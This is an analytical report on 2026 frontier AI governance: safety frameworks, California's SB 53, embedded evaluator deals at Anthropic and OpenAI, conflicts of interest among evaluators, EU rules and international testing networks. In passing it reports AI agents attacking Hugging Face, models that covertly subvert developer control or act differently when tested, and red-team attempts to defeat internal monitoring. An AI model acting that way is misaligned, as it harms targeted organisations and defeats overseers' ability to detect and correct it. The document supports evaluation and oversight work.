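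The index has serious weaknesses as a measure of conduct. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. One reviewer runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Much of the evidence is what companies publish about themselves. The first edition appeared in November 2024, after the earliest frameworks, so there are no scores from before those frameworks to compare with. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

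OpenAI's next actions are better evidence. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Critical is the highest level in its framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many Astra projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

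The framework seems to have mattered here. OpenAI had defined the level long before it had a commercial reason to dispute it, and it disclosed the finding within a day. But the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI suspended only part of its work. The finding was provisional, which may justify a partial response. The Hugging Face attack, only weeks earlier, would have been a reason for caution even without a framework, although OpenAI denied that the attack was the only reason. The company also began to rewrite the framework just as its models were reaching the thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says that the company now requires a safety review before a model can advance from one stage to the next.

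Anthropic sometimes does more than its policy requires. The policy makes outside review mandatory only in narrow circumstances, mainly when a model could automate AI research and the public report omits important information. Yet METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reporting several times in 2026. Judging the companies only by their written policies would underrate Anthropic and overrate xAI.

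### When California made frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The required contents closely match METR's original list, except for the planned response.

| METR's component (2023) | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Limits | Describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Protections | Describe safeguards and security against theft |
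| Evaluation | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model |
| Response | Describe how assessments enter into decisions on release and extensive internal use |
| Accountability | Say how far outside evaluators took part; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |

The law sets no threshold itself and doesn't require developers to pause. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but they don't have to give any third party access. The law therefore requires roughly what most developers had already accepted, and omits the commitment that the leading companies were abandoning.

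SB 53's most important addition is a legal duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks. Ignoring a framework used to risk embarrassment, but now it also risks breaking the law. This gives careless developers a reason to take their frameworks seriously, though it also gives careful developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps its legal document separate from its voluntary framework. OpenAI (2026) says that the voluntary framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. This separation lets a company make more ambitious promises in its voluntary framework without creating a legal duty to keep them, but those promises may also stay the easiest to withdraw.

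New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, the legal publisher Mondaq reported in April 2026, so if it has already influenced developers, that is only because they expected it.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law is the simplest explanation, and a developer that publishes a framework because California requires one is not following Anthropic. But Anthropic may deserve some credit for the law. If California would have passed a weaker law, or none, without Anthropic's published policy, then Anthropic is partly responsible for what its rivals do differently, even though the law compels them.

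It is again hard to say how much credit the first frameworks deserve. METR's 2023 proposal cites a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, as already discussing responsible scaling. Legislators were therefore interested almost as soon as Anthropic was, and METR had designed the idea with regulation in mind. Anthropic and the other early adopters showed that companies could write such policies and stay in business, which made it difficult for developers to tell California that the requirement was impractical. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index to suggest that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. SB 53 replaces the part of that system that was holding up best by requiring developers in California to publish their thresholds, but they still decide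 for themselves whether to stop when a model crosses one.

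## Did rivals match Anthropic's embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve. As a first step, he wanted developers to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He committed Anthropic to doing this, although California's SB 53 does not require developers to let outside evaluators in. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to do likewise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access".

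By mid-November both companies had signed agreements with evaluators. OpenAI had copied some of Anthropic's terms but left out those that would have reduced its control the most.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with unintended aims could do harm in that period, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack,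 which arose much earlier in development.

This is a good argument about where evaluators need to look, but it doesn't settle how much freedom they need once they are inside. Most of the later disputes were about that freedom.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the association that Conrad Stosz chairs, published an open letter on the subject. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they call on all frontier developers to embed evaluators and set five conditions:

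1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
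4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can stay closed.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a large say in what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story, explains that this is hard to settle because the same information may be both valuable intellectual property and important for judging a model's risks. The way a company trains a model, for example, could easily be both.

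On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in them. METR therefore probably helped shape the example Anthropic set.

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company laptops, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that models won't do what their developers intend). METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require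 redactions in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it generally tries to share them when there is a strong enough reason. METR's team also works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

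Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about Anthropic choosing its own evaluator.

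Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

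SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. A tiered system lets a developer try out an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. But it also lets a company truthfully advertise its best terms while giving them to only one organisation, and a rival could copy the system and put every evaluator in the first tier.

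### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and thezvi describe a different job for each evaluator.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed models, periods and questions |
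| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

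Apollo's agreement is the closest equivalent to METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI had also tried a smaller version of embedding. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The table compares that pilot with the two later agreements.

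| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Scope | The monitoring system | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
| Systems | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or architecture | Relevant code, training data and unfinished models; OpenAI can withhold some information |
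| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| Right to publish | A broad summary; the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI | Its own assessments, with no veto | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | The evaluators could not independently disclose them | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Can cover evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
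| Payment | METR takes no fees; no terms reported for Redwood | METR takes no fees | No terms reported |

Apollo's six people over four months amount to roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with no more than about six person-weeks in the summer pilot. OpenAI has therefore come close to Anthropic in staffing, at least for the first four months. It has also brought in more organisations for substantial work, which fits the letter's second condition better than Anthropic's reliance on METR does.

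The two companies differ most in what an evaluator can do with something it hears from an employee. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard often fails. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The warning can therefore still lead to a published finding, but OpenAI learns that Apollo is looking into the matter.

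UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, since Apollo would need to know what was in the data to tell whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold it.

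On Anthropic's scale, Apollo's terms are closest to the second tier. Transluce seems to fall between the first and second, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers hardly fits the scale.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Most of the outside specialists who commented thought OpenAI had not matched Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. If employees outside the approved group approach Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage those with the most to say.

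Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual points largely agree with other accounts. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly but got a single training run, within which it can choose what to investigate and how.

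thezvi adds that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important gap, because neither a safety framework nor a law that enforces one is worth much if nobody outside can tell whether the developer complies. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. That would fill part of the gap.

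Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, described watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise, and getting no good answer. Former employees with a grievance aren't neutral witnesses, but Balesni's account fits the terms OpenAI later published.

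OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It describes the agreements as a first phase, says it developed its protocols with the evaluators' input, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

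This is partly right. A company that lets outsiders see its training code risks exposing its secrets, so it may be sensible to begin with narrow studies. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. The claim about missing standards is weaker. There was no agreed standard, but the evaluators had published their conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had examples to work from. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to give an evaluator the same access as an employee. OpenAI has embedded evaluators as it promised, but so far it has not given them the access it promised.

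The evaluators also compromised. Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance, Stosz, signed the September letter, and Apollo argued that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee has. Both organisations then accepted less. They may reasonably have thought that a limited study was better than none, and an evaluator that refuses an offer can't easily force the developer to improve it.

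### Who checks the evaluators?

Access is of little use to the public if the evaluator has a reason to favour the developer. The open letter's signatories cite AEF-1, the forum's minimum operating conditions, as one way to standardise protections. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers points such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the early adopters.

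Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the document is full of loopholes. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. It misses someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well; PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. He cites METR's November assessment of how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

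That answer was literally correct, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR evidently did not hide them, perhaps because AEF-1 also has the general rule on disclosing conflicts. The example shows a badly worded question more than a concealed conflict. His stronger case is a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

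Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly rule out control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing company may join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

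Goodfire may also have a conflict of interest involving OpenAI. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire might still hope for another offer.

Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of relatives, friends and colleagues, and says it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He says the forum's members have many such links to the industry through funders and former employers.

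His hardest objection to meet is that an evaluator may soften its findings so that the developer invites it back. Longer questionnaires would reveal recent jobs and family shareholdings, but every evaluator that depends on voluntary access has this incentive, and disclosing it does not remove it. The letter's fourth condition, funding that continues after an unwelcome report, is a partial remedy. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide which evaluators return.

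Bak-Coleman reviewed AEF-1 after people involved in the forum sent it to him in response to an earlier post of his. The signatories of the September letter had already conceded that their list was incomplete and that far more work was necessary. That is a fair general answer to him, but it doesn't close any of the particular gaps.

### Does access produce evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the promised access yield useful results. This proved hard in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan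 Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More documents would not have helped much, because the evaluators were short of time and reliable tools for reading what they already had.

Longer stays should ease this problem, and so should a precise question. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
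- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can use each claim to decide what records to request, and its reports will also list the questions it could not assess. A vague six-month assignment could produce a less useful report, so the narrow scope that OpenAI's critics dislike has some scientific merit. But a narrow study finds only the kinds of problems that someone anticipated. METR partly makes up for this because it is free to search for unexpected failures, but only in one training run.

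Infobae points out that OpenAI's power to limit the published evidence could prevent outsiders from checking how Apollo reached its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions could have a similar effect, though they cover narrower categories. In both cases readers have to trust the evaluator about whatever is withheld, so conflicts of interest matter more for embedded evaluators than for someone who publishes a test anybody can repeat.

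Outside work has already informed the public about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on this, probably METR's November assessment. The report added to concern that developers are approaching the point where AI could build stronger AI by itself.

Neither company's reported terms specify what it must do if an evaluator finds something alarming. They cover access and reporting but set no threshold for delaying a release or stopping a training run.

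### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

OpenAI already allowed outside testing when Amodei wrote his essay. It said in November 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and that outsiders had tested GPT-5 for hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Evaluators then came onto its premises for the summer pilot and the Hugging Face inquiry. Both came before 12 September, so the essay can't explain why OpenAI first let evaluators in.

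Anthropic may have had an earlier influence. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, four months before OpenAI began a similar exercise. But METR took part in both, so it could have brought the idea to OpenAI without OpenAI paying much attention to Anthropic. METR played much the same role in spreading safety frameworks.

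Altman's pledge is a clearer case of a reaction to the essay. He posted it on social media the same day, and because such a post takes only minutes to write, the timing is good evidence that the essay prompted it. Without the essay, OpenAI might have promised embedded evaluators later or in vaguer words, and it probably would not have promised employee-like access that day.

The pledge had less effect on the agreements. When OpenAI announced them, it said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, whereas thezvi writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. The accord is voluntary and would have allowed a much smaller programme, so it can't explain six people staying for four months. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, too late to have prompted agreements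 that had taken weeks to negotiate. But the state's investigation was already under way, and OpenAI had its own strong reason to seek outside reassurance after its agents attacked another company.

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced the terms is a small change in how OpenAI treated redactions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In October Anthropic let METR challenge redactions publicly, and in November OpenAI let Apollo explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the accord obviously required that change. But METR had asked developers for openness about redactions the day before Anthropic's announcement, and some earlier evaluations had allowed it, so OpenAI may have been giving in to evaluators rather than following Anthropic.

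Anthropic's terms also gave evaluators bargaining power. After October, OpenAI could no longer say that no serious company would let outsiders publish without a veto, and it had to explain why it couldn't do what its closest rival was doing.

Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour, in posts that the forum's letter cites alongside those of Amodei and Altman. Google, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) later signed the accord, which had a looser pledge on outside evaluation, but Microsoft did not. The October and November reports by NDTV and Boise State Public Radio describe embedded programmes only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other companies may have made private arrangements. If they had no such programmes, neither Anthropic's example nor the accord was enough to persuade a developer that had not just had an incident like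 OpenAI's.

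## Can a government lead beyond its borders without a treaty?

A developer can offer its rivals little more than an example and some free test code. A government can also make testing a condition of selling in its market, employ its own evaluators, call other governments together, or persuade companies to sign a pledge. The European Union, Britain, Finland and Norway, the United States and California have each tried at least one of these. None of them can give orders abroad, so each depends on others there choosing to cooperate.

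### Testing as the price of entry to Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow EU rules worldwide, although the rules bind them only in the EU. Companies choose to comply elsewhere, usually because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Bradford names five conditions for the effect.

| Condition | What it means | How AI evaluation fits |
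|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market costs a company more than complying | Europe is a large market, but it also needs American models |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the skill and power to enforce its rules | The EU can test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, if it has enough specialists |
| Strict rules | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | US federal law has no equivalent duty |
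| Inelastic targets | Companies can't escape by moving | The rules protect people in Europe, wherever the developer is based |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions for separate markets are impractical or expensive | True of tests, much less true of release decisions and reports |

The AI Act's main evaluation duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, try to break their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the duties in the Act. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result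 is sound within the test) and external validity (it also holds outside the test). Few evaluators today would claim to achieve external validity reliably.

A developer can't easily confine a test's findings to one region. Once it has measured a model's hacking ability for European regulators, the result also applies to the model it sells to Americans. Releases are much easier to separate by region. A developer whose tests take six weeks could sell a model in the United States at once and in Europe six weeks later. This would comply with the Act, but the tests would come too late to protect the first users. Reports can also be restricted by region. Under the code, developers send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public and other governments don't learn what they contain.

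OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both the EU code and Californian law in one document, so at least its paperwork is shared across the two jurisdictions. But the document doesn't show that OpenAI would delay an American release because of a European duty. If a developer held a model back everywhere because of a requirement found only in EU law, that would be much better evidence that developers apply EU requirements worldwide (the Brussels effect).

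The EU's market power is also less secure than it looks. EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 to discuss how to rely less on foreign AI. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), their preparatory note listed dependencies on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software. A developer that kept its best model out of Europe would therefore hurt European businesses as well as itself. António Costa, the president of the European Council, still argued that experience with the AI Act equips the EU to help shape international standards. He named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to do this. In all three, the EU would have to persuade governments that do not need its permission to sell in Europe.

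According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement would take years to negotiate and would rather the EU used the power it has. He argues that strict enforcement of existing European law and of laws against hacking could end irresponsible conduct quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. That timing is optimistic, given how long such cases take in court, but he is right that the EU has more leverage over a company that sells in Europe than over a foreign government.

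Governments can also copy EU rules into their own law, which Bradford treats as a separate form of the effect. California timed its watermarking requirements for AI-generated content to match the EU's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that regulation in one place paves the way for rules in another. Governments have copied EU rules on evaluation much less.

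This route burdens developers most, but it also burdens Europeans if they get models late. A developer can reject the code and refuse to apply EU rules outside the EU, but it can avoid the Act itself only by leaving the EU market.

### Lending out evaluators

Britain leads mainly by testing models itself. In 2023, the government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and started with far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In an early account of its work, AISI reported that it had published test results for four language models from major companies, carried out several pre-release tests, and begun joint testing with its American counterpart.

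Neither institute began with legal power to demand access to models. Developers probably gave them access because government evaluators charge nothing and know things about weapons and hacking that companies don't. The arrangement has improved some products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent was working with. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British evaluators sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

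These are the easiest findings for a developer to act on, because the repair takes only a day and no company wants outsiders controlling its customers' computers. The findings show that a government institute can strengthen a product's safeguards, but not that it can persuade a company to withhold a product.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. A government institute could ask the developer both questions before testing begins. If the developer can't name any result that would delay the release, the institute might do better to test something else, or to write its report for the public and other governments.

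An institute can influence testing in more places through its software than through its staff. NAAIMES mentions two packages that come with many public tests installed, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. A small government or new evaluator that uses Inspect saves a lot of work and adopts British choices about how to run and record a test without any negotiation. It still has to do its own testing to benefit, as it would with test code that a developer publishes.

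Taxpayers in one country pay for this work while people everywhere benefit, so other governments have a reason to free-ride. A developer can also refuse testing by not offering access to its model, unless it has already released the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anybody can then download and test it.

### Ten governments and one handbook

The British and American institutes belong to the Network. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The coordinator helps shape the Network's work on measurement, which gives Britain influence over the agenda but no authority over the other nine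 members.

The Network's purpose changed along with its name. When leaders agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in 2024, the UK government expected members to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". By the end of 2025, the emphasis was on the science of measurement and public trust, which the government considers vital if people are to adopt AI.

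The narrower purpose may have helped keep all the members in, though it can also be read as a retreat, since a group that monitors accidents is more useful in an emergency than one that compares methods. The US government is hostile to international control of AI, yet it was still a member in July 2026, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* publicized an earlier list of practices the members had agreed on. The Network's first full guidance, published that July, builds most heavily on NIST's own draft, as Büthe and Mattli's work on early preparation would suggest.

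The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often with another language model as the grader.

| Part of a standard | What the guidance settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The test | How to choose one: define what it measures, inspect its questions, and check that it is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data | How to build a new test |
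| The way of running it | Grade every model by the same criteria; record each change to the procedure and its effect | Whether a smaller, cheaper version of a test is good practice |
| The threshold and its consequence | Nothing | How to interpret a result, and what should follow from it |
| The report | State the purpose of the evaluation and document the method | How much evaluators should make public |
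| Access and independence | Nothing | What developers should let evaluators see |

The guidance is most useful on comparisons. Suppose evaluators in Japan and Kenya give two models the same question in the same words, and one model misinterprets the wording. Its lower score is then poor evidence of its knowledge. Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may adapt their questions to each model to find out the most it can do. To test whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, they should keep the prompts the same.

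Evaluators should also check an automatic grader against human judgement on a representative sample of answers. The members warn that evaluators who automate may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. This advice is sound, but the guidance itself has a similar limitation, since it covers the tests that are easiest to automate.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* leaves out much of what worries governments about frontier models. Its exclusions include attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human do something dangerous. The simulated company network on which Mythos Preview succeeded would be out of scope because it tests an agent, though many of the recommended practices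 would still apply. AISI says the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

Members have also tested models together. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* describes one exercise in which they examined two models in ten languages. They wrote 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity, and set 40 hacking tasks for agents. A single institute would struggle to cover so many languages, but each member of the Network could contribute its own. Both models had open weights, so no developer could refuse the test. A joint test of an unreleased model would need the developer's permission, and the developer would have to trust ten governments with the model instead of one.

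The members share the cost of the Network. Any member or developer can ignore the guidance. China is not a member, so it has not helped write the methods and has little reason to use them.

### What did nearly 30 countries endorse?

Countries without a leading AI developer have less to offer evaluators and less to withhold from companies. Finland and Norway tried to make up for this with numbers. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, the text of which is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

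- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

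The first request is ambiguous. A company can make testing mandatory for its own staff, but only a government can make it mandatory for companies, and the signatories did not promise to do so. The third request is the most ambitious, although the word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to anything. The statement doesn't define the thresholds.

The number of backers depends on the date and what is counted. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish-language announcement from the President of the Republic of Finland. They included two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. In October, Jefferson Public Radio reported nearly 30 countries, citing the Finnish foreign ministry. Leaders from 31 countries then joined an online meeting, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October, though attending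 did not in itself mean endorsing the text. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that the meeting's main result was that experts from interested countries would study possible international mechanisms.

Which governments did not sign matters more than the exact number that did. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore had signed. The other five had agreed on how to run a test but had not, at that point, joined the call for developers to submit to one.

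Signing required little sacrifice. Støre recalled that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. A government would normally take longer to agree to a real sacrifice. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The investment is better evidence of commitment than the signature, though it funds research rather than a shared standard.

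The statement did not change the US government's position. The day after its launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Many analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support, since the countries pressing for one mostly use AI rather than build it.

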